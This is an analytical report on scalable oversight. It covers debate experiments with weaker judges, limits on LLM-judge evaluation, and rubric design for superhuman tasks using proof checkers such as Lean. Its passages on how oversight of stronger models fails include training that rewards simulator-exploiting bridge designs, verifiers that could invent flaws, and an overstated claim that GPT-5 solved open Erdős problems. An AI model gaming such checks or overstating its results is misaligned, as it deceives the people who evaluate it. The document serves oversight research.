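When an article is hidden from the judge, even a mediocre argument gives the judge new facts. If no article is hidden, the transcript offers only reasoning, and the judge needs some of the skill it lacks to tell good reasoning from bad. Judges did best when they could read the article themselves, and this was true even of the weakest judge. The judges in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues also did better with the source in front of them.

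A pipeline tested only on questions with a hidden document will therefore probably look more useful than it would be on questions that are simply too hard for the judge. Better debaters also raised the judge's accuracy more when they had an article to quote from.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an arrangement closer to a rubric, in which a single model chooses the answer it believes, argues for it and replies to the judge's questions. On the text questions where everyone saw the same material, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time, but the judge was about as likely to accept its advice when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding a second model to argue the other side made the judge much better at rejecting wrong advice, though somewhat worse at accepting right advice.

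Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debate on three sets of expert-level questions with no hidden document. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about what they would get by guessing between one right and one wrong answer. When the two models instead looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and were free to change their answers, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. That figure is optimistic for superhuman tasks, where the models could both be wrong, because the test included only questions on which they initially disagreed and at least one was right.

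### People who changed their minds and models that mostly did not

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger study of the skill gap, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. For example, one true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and its false counterpart is that the government funded early research and then dropped the idea as unworkable.

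Each participant chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, including one in which a single model argued for one of the statements.

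Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while the single adviser left it nearly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. These percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate condition, 38 of them right before and 53 after, and 80 people in the single-adviser condition. The improvement looks real, but people who were only guessing could plausibly get 53 out of 92 right. Part of the gain came from starting well below 50%. The final gap between the two conditions was 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6. The study is therefore good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but weak evidence that they judged well afterwards.

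The model judges did not gain consistently. The table gives their accuracy in percent when Carro and colleagues did not assign them a belief beforehand.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
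| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

These models are weaker than the debater, but all of them had far more knowledge of the topics than the participants did. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and most of these facts were probably in the models' training data. When the researchers instructed the judges to hold a true or a false belief, GPT-4o improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. A model told to believe something false is a poor substitute for one that lacks the correct information, since it may just be following the instruction.

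The models were more accurate than the participants both before and after, except for Gemma-3-4B, which fell below the participants' final score, so the study does not show that people are better overseers than models, as its title could suggest. It shows more clearly that the value of help depends on what the judge is missing. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the debater and the stronger judges was narrow, and that no domain expert verified the statements.

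### What carries over to rubrics

A test of rubrics needs a condition in which the judge grades alone. In the debate experiments, judges sometimes did worse with help from a stronger model than without it, and nobody would have noticed without this baseline. The judge should also lack the same thing in the test that it will lack in real use. If it will lack skill, a test that only withholds a document will give too favourable a result.

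The single adviser's results are a reason for concern about rubrics, because nobody in the pipeline opposes a rubric author's mistakes either. Unlike the adviser, a rubric also can't answer the judge's doubts. This may matter less, since Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut debates and consultations from three rounds to one. But participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues exchanged about 11 messages with the model per exam question, and some found it useful to restart the chat and ask about each option separately, which a judge with a finished rubric can't do.

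In other respects a rubric is safer than a debate. The author writes it before seeing any answer, so the author can't tailor an argument to make a particular bad answer look good. Checking whether an answer gives 9 also takes less skill than choosing between two persuasive speeches. These are reasons to expect weak judges to do better with rubrics than with debates, but none of the experiments in this part tested this.

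### How many hidden answers the test needs

Reference answers are expensive, so a team may hope to use a few to correct the judge's bias and then rely on thousands of its cheap verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how little this can reduce the number of reference answers needed when the judge is no better than the model it grades.

Let $s$ be 1 if an answer is really correct and 0 if not, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The aim is to estimate the evaluated model's true score $b$, the average of $s$. The team has $n$ answers with both a true label and a verdict, and $N$ more with only a verdict. The standard correction, prediction-powered inference, is

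$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j).$$

The first term is the average verdict, and the second uses the labelled answers to estimate how far the verdicts are off. A refined version mixes this estimate with the plain average of the labels in the best proportion. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$, the refined version needs at least $(1-\rho^2)$ times as many labels as the plain average, however large $N$ is. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method does better with pass-or-fail verdicts. They then prove that

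$$0.5 \le P(s = \tilde s) \le b \quad \Rightarrow \quad \rho^2 \le 0.5.$$

If the judge's accuracy is no higher than the evaluated model's, at least half of the labels are still necessary.

Suppose the evaluated model's true score is 0.8 and the team wants a standard error of 0.02. Without a judge, the team would need $0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.02^2 = 400$ labels. A judge that passes 85% of correct answers and fails 60% of wrong ones agrees with the truth on $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 80\%$ of answers, the same as the model's score. Its $\rho^2$ is about 0.18, so the team still needs about 329 labels even with a million extra verdicts. A judge that fails every wrong answer and passes 75% of correct ones also agrees with the truth 80% of the time, but it reduces the number of labels needed to 250. At a score of 0.8, no judge covered by the theorem can do better, and the floor of 200 can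 be approached only as the model's score approaches 100%.

The theorem assumes that the team picks the labelled questions at random and has no separate model of which questions mislead the judge. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts doesn't raise the limit for this correction method. A better judge does raise it, from a factor of two to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. The example can't reach that limit either, because at a score of 0.8 the best such judge with pass-or-fail verdicts only reduces the count from 400 to about 167. Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks, a multiple-choice exam and a set of conversations. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

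The theorem doesn't apply when grading is easier than answering. Including the right answer in a rubric makes grading easier, so the theorem matters most for reference-free rubrics, whose answers are only as good as the author. For these rubrics, the judge in the formulas is the whole pipeline, including the author.

If the evaluated models are better than the author, the scores may rank them backwards. Suppose the author gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right and writes its answers into the rubrics. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the other 20 questions, a model loses the mark exactly when it is right. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 85, although B is the better model. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and the evaluated models are right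 wherever the judge is right.

On a superhuman task, $n$ is zero, so no correction is possible. Labels from easier questions can't replace the missing labels, because they measure the pipeline's bias only on those questions.

### Splitting the questions by difficulty

The team therefore has to find out how the pipeline's errors change as questions get harder. It can start by having the author answer each test question ten times without the reference. The share of correct attempts is the author's solve rate for that question. The author should make these attempts separately from writing the rubric, so that one lucky guess doesn't both classify the question and produce a good rubric for it.

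The judge then grades the same answers with no rubric, with a reference-free rubric and with one that the author wrote after reading the reference. The gain from the reference is the difference in accuracy between the last two. If the reference-free rubric names the right answer with probability $r$, the judge's accuracy is $a$ when the rubric is right and $w$ when it is wrong, and the gain is

$$\text{Gain}(r) = a - \big[r a + (1-r) w\big] = (1-r)(a-w).$$

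Suppose half the graded answers are correct, and the judge is 95% accurate with a correct rubric and 60% accurate with no rubric. With a wrong rubric, it fails every correct answer and passes the 40% of wrong answers that repeat the author's mistake, so its accuracy is $w = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$.

| Author's solve rate | Reference-free rubric | Rubric with reference | Gain from the reference |
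|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.95 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | 0.365 | 0.95 | 0.585 |

With these invented numbers, the reference-free rubric does more harm than good once the solve rate falls below about 46%. The harm is greater when the author and the evaluated model tend to make the same mistakes. If all the wrong answers repeat the author's error, $w$ falls to zero and the threshold rises to about 63%.

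Real curves will be less regular, partly because judges also struggle with hard material. In *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well judges apply single criteria, strong models such as Qwen3-235B reached about 90% balanced accuracy on the easy cases. On the hard ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only about 56%, little better than guessing. If harder questions need criteria that are harder to apply, the judge may fail with either rubric, and the gain from the reference will shrink to nothing. This could be mistaken for a sign that the author no longer needs references. Plotting all three accuracies against the solve rate, as well as the gain, prevents this mistake.

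Nobody can compute the solve rate for a question with no known answer, but the team can still measure how often the author's ten attempts agree with one another. It should therefore plot the results against agreement as well as solve rate, and find out how often the author is wrong when all ten attempts agree. Those errors are the most dangerous because, on a superhuman task, the agreement would make the wrong answers look the most reliable.

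### When extrapolation is unsafe

Cotra's post ends with a tentative guess that methods for helping less capable people match experts have a good chance of continuing to work once no better human exists, provided that the methods worked in several fields and did not use the experts' knowledge. The team can test this assumption on a small scale by setting aside the hardest fifth of its answered questions, predicting the pipeline's accuracy on them from the trend in the rest, and comparing the prediction with the result. If the prediction is off by 15 points, the team has no good reason to trust the trend on questions that nobody has answered.

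Passing this check is still limited evidence, because somebody has already answered every test question. Unanswered questions may need methods that no test question required. Low agreement among the author's attempts is one warning sign. If the attempts agree less often on the new questions than on any group of questions the team tested, the curve doesn't cover them.

Extrapolation is also unsafe if a rubric written without the reference answer is already no better than having no rubric on the hardest questions, or if the missing information cannot be recovered. A pipeline that passes on exam questions would still misdiagnose many of the hospital's patients.

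The questions that best represent a superhuman task are those the evaluated model gets right and the author gets wrong. An ordinary test set may contain few of them, because teams usually choose their strongest model as the author. Teams can get more by using last year's model as the author and evaluating this year's. If the pipeline then ranks the newer model below one that scores worse against the withheld answers, the same error could happen with today's best author, and no one could detect it on questions without known answers.

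## Writing rubrics when nobody has the answer

People may still recognise a correct answer to a superhuman task when a model produces one. Whether they can recognise it mostly determines what a rubric can contain.

Take the number 8051 and ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it. One way to find them is to notice that 8051 is 49 less than 8100, so that

$$8051 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97.$$

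Checking a proposed factorization of 8051 takes one multiplication. An author who has never factored a number can write the whole rubric, "gives two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051", and a judge with a calculator can apply it. With the number changed, the same rubric works for the product of two very large secret primes, which no existing solver can factor.

Most hard questions are less convenient. The table sorts some superhuman tasks by how people could check an answer.

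| Task | How people could check an answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a very large number | Multiply the factors | Nothing |
| Prove an open conjecture in a formal language | Run a proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the question |
| Prove an open conjecture in ordinary prose | Have experts read it | Errors that the readers overlook |
| Predict whether a new drug will work | Run a trial | Effects that appear after the trial ends |
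| Advise a government on a decision it makes once | Argue about it | Nearly everything, since nobody sees the alternatives |

A rubric author can sometimes make a task checkable by asking for the answer in a different form. If a model proves a conjecture in prose, experts have to read the proof to check it. If the model writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument, someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the conjecture, but the program checks the rest.

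### Questions built from their answers

Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 to get 8051 knows its factors even if they can't factor numbers. This privileged information about the answer comes from building the question, so it stays useful as the evaluated model improves.

Knowing the primes doesn't help in grading the original question, because a judge can check an answer by multiplying. It helps when a judge can confirm what an answer contains but not what it leaves out. Suppose the question asks for every way to write 8051 as the difference between the squares of two positive whole numbers. There are exactly two, $90^2 - 7^2$ and $4026^2 - 4025^2$, one for each way of splitting 8051 into two factors. A judge can verify any pair of squares by arithmetic, but an answer that gives only the second pair would pass. Whoever chose the primes knows that a pair is missing. A rubric author who doesn't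 know the primes can require the answer to list the prime factors, from which anyone can work out the number of ways.

The same trick works in other fields. An author can differentiate a function and ask for the integral of the result, or pick a disease and have a simulator generate the symptoms. But it only works for questions that people know how to construct from the answer. Multiplying known primes doesn't help anyone factor a number that came from somewhere else, and an open conjecture has no known proof to start from. Integrals built from simple functions also have simple answers, so a model may do better on them than on integrals that come up in engineering.

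First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gets its private information from a different source. Its contributors supply questions from their own research that they have solved but not published. Their proofs guarantee that each question has an answer, but don't make the grading automatic. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that thirty expert referees read the second round's 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the 10 problems had at least one passing submission. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten, acknowledges that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". The company first claimed six solutions to that set and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. This source will no longer give an advantage when the evaluated models can solve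 problems that the contributors can't.

### Running the answer

A computer can often check an answer that is a program or a mathematical object. The author can write criteria such as "the program sorts a million records in under a second" or "no two linked points of the graph have the same colour" without knowing how to produce such a program or graph. Nobody has to trust a model's reasoning to get the result of a run, though the result isn't outside information, because it follows from the program.

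Adamczewski and Bloom describe two benchmarks of open problems that rely on such checks, HorizonMath with 101 problems and FrontierMath: Open Problems with 50. They also list what goes wrong:

- HorizonMath accepts a proposed formula if its value agrees with a known number to many decimal places. A model could simply write out the decimals, so the benchmark needs a model judge to reject such answers.
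- In July 2026 the organisers of FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems because their checking programs were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.
- A program can confirm that an object works but usually can't confirm that none exists. The organisers estimate that 10 to 40% of their problems have no solution of the required form, so no model could ever pass them.

Passing the check may be only strong evidence that a solution is correct, so the benchmark's organisers include the solution in the headline score only after a mathematician has confirmed it (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

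A simulator can also leave out conditions that affect whether a design works. Suppose a model designs bridges and the rubric requires each one to hold a given load in simulation. If the simulator ignores wind, bridges that would fall in a gale can get full marks, and training on those marks favours designs that save material by giving up wind resistance.

### What a proof checker settles

FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in September 2026, is the most complete replacement so far for a missing reference answer. It contains 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the official Lean statement from Lean's standard axioms.

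The rubric in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) has one criterion and the judge is a program, so the rubric's author doesn't need to be able to solve the problems. The verdict means the same thing however capable the evaluated model is. In the scored runs, with a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models solved none. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, counting those from outside the benchmark.

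People still have to check the statements. Fifty came from an existing library, and an automatic pipeline translated the other 18. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, compared each translation with the original. Reading a few lines of Lean is much easier than reading a long proof, but a mistake at this step makes any later verdict on that statement irrelevant.

A dispute about physics depends on this step. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. To solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and win $1 million, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a property called a mass gap. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the theory exists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the Lean code, about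 a million lines, with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a physics blog post, argues that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, the committee includes Jaffe, who wrote that description with Edward Witten, so the objection may not settle the matter. If the objection is right, the checker correctly accepted a proof of a weaker theorem than the prize requires, and running it again would not reveal the difference.

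A Lean proof also doesn't certify the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a deliberately wrong proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ for every $x \ge -1$. The proof factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, when it equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They asked GPT-6 Astra to formalize the proof in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A grader who relied on Lean alone would have passed the wrong argument.

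They found such mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate needs four extra derivatives in the written proof but five in the closest Lean version. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A rubric that gives marks for the written argument needs a separate criterion for whether that argument matches the Lean code.

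Proof checkers can reject good mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, sometimes because Lean's library lacks a standard result that the argument uses. A valid proof may also teach people little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. If the user wants to understand why fluids behave as they do, a proof checker can assess only part of the task.

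### 722 manuscripts, some of them checked

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, largely produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Confidence in the other results depends on the model's skill and on whoever reads them.

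Retraction Watch's digest *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a single sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used that manuscript's construction. OpenAI revised 14 more. Reports conflict on who found the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's account that an internal audit found it. A judge that graded each manuscript separately could have passed the two dependent ones, since each relied on a result that looked established. A rubric for work like this needs a criterion covering what the argument takes from elsewhere and whether anyone has checked it.

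The checked manuscripts can't be used to estimate how many of the unchecked ones are correct, because correct arguments are probably easier for a model to formalise. A random sample of the unchecked ones would give a fair estimate. If experts read 30 and found no serious error, the error rate would be below about 10% with 95% confidence, since $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. The main difficulty is finding the experts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, thought seven were relevant, and found only one that had a formal check.

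Asking another model takes less effort, but its answer is harder to interpret. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) showed one of the prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it "a serious hallucination". Sol may have found a real gap or failed to follow a correct argument from a stronger model, and its verdict would look the same either way.

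### Later results and the user's requirements

Some answers can be checked if the author waits. A trial shows whether a drug worked, and a laboratory can test a predicted chemical reaction. Models can't work out these results for themselves, so the results stay useful however strong the models become. The author can write the criterion before the result exists, as long as it fixes the measurement, the date and the threshold.

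The main drawback is delay, since a result that arrives in five years can't train this year's model. A single outcome is also weak evidence about skill, because a careless forecast sometimes comes true. Suppose one model is right on 70% of independent yes-or-no questions and another on 60%. After $n$ questions each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} \approx \frac{0.67}{\sqrt n},$$

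so the gap of 0.10 reaches two standard errors only after about 180 questions. And when an answer recommends a course of action, the world shows what happened to the option somebody chose and nothing about the others.

Newly solved problems are another source of privileged information, though a temporary one, because models with earlier knowledge cutoffs did not see the solutions in training. Epoch AI notes that, as of 29 October, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models it had evaluated was June 2026, earlier than any of the 17 solutions. A team could use those solutions as references to test these models, provided the models had no internet access.

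The user's requirements stay useful to the rubric author longest, because they are facts about the user. A hospital may accept only treatments it can give on site, and a prize committee may reject a proof of weak existence. But these requirements don't help the author judge whether an answer is true. Users also forget to mention some requirements until they see an answer that breaks one, so the author should expect to revise this part of the rubric.

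### An author no stronger than the model it grades

Without privileged information, a rubric that states the answer is useful if its author is more likely to be right than the evaluated model. The author has no such advantage when the strongest available model must both write the rubric and answer the question. Training the author on questions with reference answers doesn't solve this, because it teaches methods, not the answers to new questions.

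Suppose author and evaluated model are copies of one model that solves a question with probability $r$. Suppose their attempts are independent and that a wrong attempt lands on one of $m$ equally common wrong answers. The judge passes an answer when it matches the author's, so

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2/m}.$$

| Solve rate $r$ | One common wrong answer | Ten equally common wrong answers |
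|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 38% |

An ungraded answer is right with probability $r$. Passing the rubric makes it more likely to be right only if the right answer is more common than each wrong one, which means $r > (1-r)/m$ when the wrong answers are split evenly among $m$ alternatives. A rubric from an equally strong author can therefore help on questions where the model's mistakes vary, but it does harm where the model usually makes the same mistake. Training the model on these scores strengthens whichever answer it already gives most often.

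On open problems, the common answer may well be wrong. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to colour its points without giving linked points the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite graphs in which every finite part can be made bipartite by removing a few links, where the number allowed grows with the size of the part. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly that number grew. GPT-6 Astra proved instead that three colours are enough if it grows slowly enough. A rubric author who knew the literature well would probably have written "constructs a graph that needs infinitely many colours", which would have failed the correct answer.

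The solution to another problem, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", also contradicted his conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that the first of these results to attract wide attention was an OpenAI model's counterexample to his 1946 conjecture. For questions like these, an author should write criteria that either a proof or a disproof can meet, even when experts are confident about the result.

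Teams outside the leading companies may have to use a rubric author weaker than the model they are evaluating. OpenAI produced its Navier–Stokes proof with a model that it had not released and describes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", so nobody else could write a rubric with an equally strong model.

An excellent author also needs a judge that can apply its criteria. A judge needs only arithmetic to check "gives two numbers whose product is 8051", but to check "justifies the bound on the derivatives", it must almost be able to write the justification itself. Splitting a proof into small steps lowers the skill needed to check each step, although somebody still has to check that the steps together prove the theorem. If the author makes a mistake, there are no true labels to reveal or correct it.

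### Grading proofs without a reference solution

An equally strong model can still be useful as a critic, because finding a mistake in a proof is often easier than writing the proof. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, is the best-known attempt to build on this. It works in several steps:

1. A verifier model reads a question and a proof, without a reference solution, and lists the problems it finds. It then gives the proof 1, 0.5 or 0 under a short rubric that is the same for every question. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0.
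2. Training rewards the verifier for matching the scores that mathematical experts gave to a set of proofs.
3. A verifier could reach the right score by inventing problems. A further model, the meta-verifier, therefore checks that the problems are real and justify the score.
4. A generator learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. It also has to assess its own proof, and it earns reward for an honest assessment.
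5. As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot. The team then runs many verifications of the same proof and uses the combined verdicts as new training labels for the verifier.

DeepSeek reported a gold-medal-level score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a large amount of computation per question.

The method needs no reference solutions, but it still uses privileged information, because the experts' scores in step 2 indicate which proofs are correct and how strict a grader should be. Only step 5 relies on capability alone, and it creates an advantage by giving the verifier much more computing time than the generator used. More runs help when the verifier misses an error by chance. If it misses an error 30% of the time, eight independent runs will all miss it with probability $0.3^8$, less than one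 in ten thousand. But if it misses the error because it accepts a false lemma, all eight runs will miss it, and the flawed proof becomes a training example labelled "correct".

The published results can't show how often that happens on open problems, because people already know the solutions to competition problems and could check the proofs. Unlike a rubric that names an answer, a generic criterion such as "Every step follows from earlier ones" applies equally to a proof and a disproof, so it wouldn't have penalised the surprising solution to the graph problem.

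### Better authors or independent checks

One view is that capability is the only advantage that scales. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that these give a program no object to check. Outside mathematics there is usually no formal language either. The supply of checks also depends on capability. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. For Yang–Mills, the formalisation was ready 37 days after the written proof. No team of people could write a million lines of Lean in that time. A stronger model therefore widens the range of questions that a program can check. For other questions, such as whether a proof is illuminating or a plan is wise, the only improvement available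 is a better judge. The experiment by Deng and colleagues also supports this view, since their newest rubric author gained almost nothing from human examples when the goal was to pick the better answer.

The opposing view is that only independent checks scale, because a capability advantage is gone once the evaluated model is the best one. Comparator needs no such advantage, and its developers designed it to withstand submitters who try to cheat. The reasons to trust a strong author come from questions that people have already answered, where its help is least necessary. OpenAI chose 722 results from its strongest mathematical model to publish, and within a day it had withdrawn or revised 17 of them. Some of those revisions were minor, but a rubric written by the same model would quite possibly have passed all 17.

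The argument for checks is stronger when the aim is to establish that a particular answer is correct. The formalisation of Navier–Stokes also supports this argument. Mathematicians trusted the result because of the proof checker, not the model's reputation. For this aim, the best use of a capable model is to turn questions into a form that can be checked. How far this can go depends on whether people can keep confirming that the checkable version is the right question. Bloom could confirm 18 short statements, but the Yang–Mills statement needed five physicists and is still in dispute. A public policy decision has no formal statement to confirm, and a score from the best available author is an informed opinion with an unknown error rate. That may still be better than no score if the team doesn't treat it as a measurement.

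### A procedure for the author

An author facing a task that seems to have no known answer can go through these steps in order.

1. Search for an existing answer. An OpenAI manager once announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found published solutions. "Open" on Bloom's website meant that he didn't know of one, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. If the search finds an answer, use it as the reference after verifying it.
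2. Settle the question with the user, including what would not count as an answer. Write these requirements into the rubric before anyone sees a result.
3. Ask for an answer that carries its own evidence, such as factors, a program, a formal proof or a list of sources. Leave the conclusion open, so that a disproof can pass as easily as a proof.
4. If no check covers the whole answer, add criteria that any correct answer must meet. Two factors of 8051 must have last digits whose product ends in 1, so 83 and 93 fail at a glance. Such criteria can expose a wrong answer but can't establish a right one.
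5. If the world will settle part of the question later, record the prediction and the test now, and leave that part of the score blank until the result arrives.
6. Write the remaining criteria with the strongest author available, preferably from a different family of models than the evaluated one, and give it more computing time. Use only the kinds of criteria that the judge applied correctly in a test with hidden answers.
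7. Report the marks from step 6 separately, and let the judge return "not settled". A single weighted sum would hide which marks anyone can verify.

For the graph problem, the result might look like this.

| Criterion | Who or what decides | What the author must know |
|---|---|---|
| Proves the Lean statement or its negation | Proof checker | Nothing about the answer |
| The Lean statement matches the question that Erdős and his colleagues asked | A mathematician who knows the problem | What the question meant |
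| The written proof uses the same argument as the Lean proof | An expert or a strong model, step by step | How to read both |
| A doctoral student in the field can follow the written proof | Several doctoral students | What the user wants from the proof |

None of the four criteria requires the author to be able to solve the problem. The third is the weakest if a model applies it, but a team can test the model beforehand on pairs of proofs the team knows don't match, like the two factorisations of the cubic.
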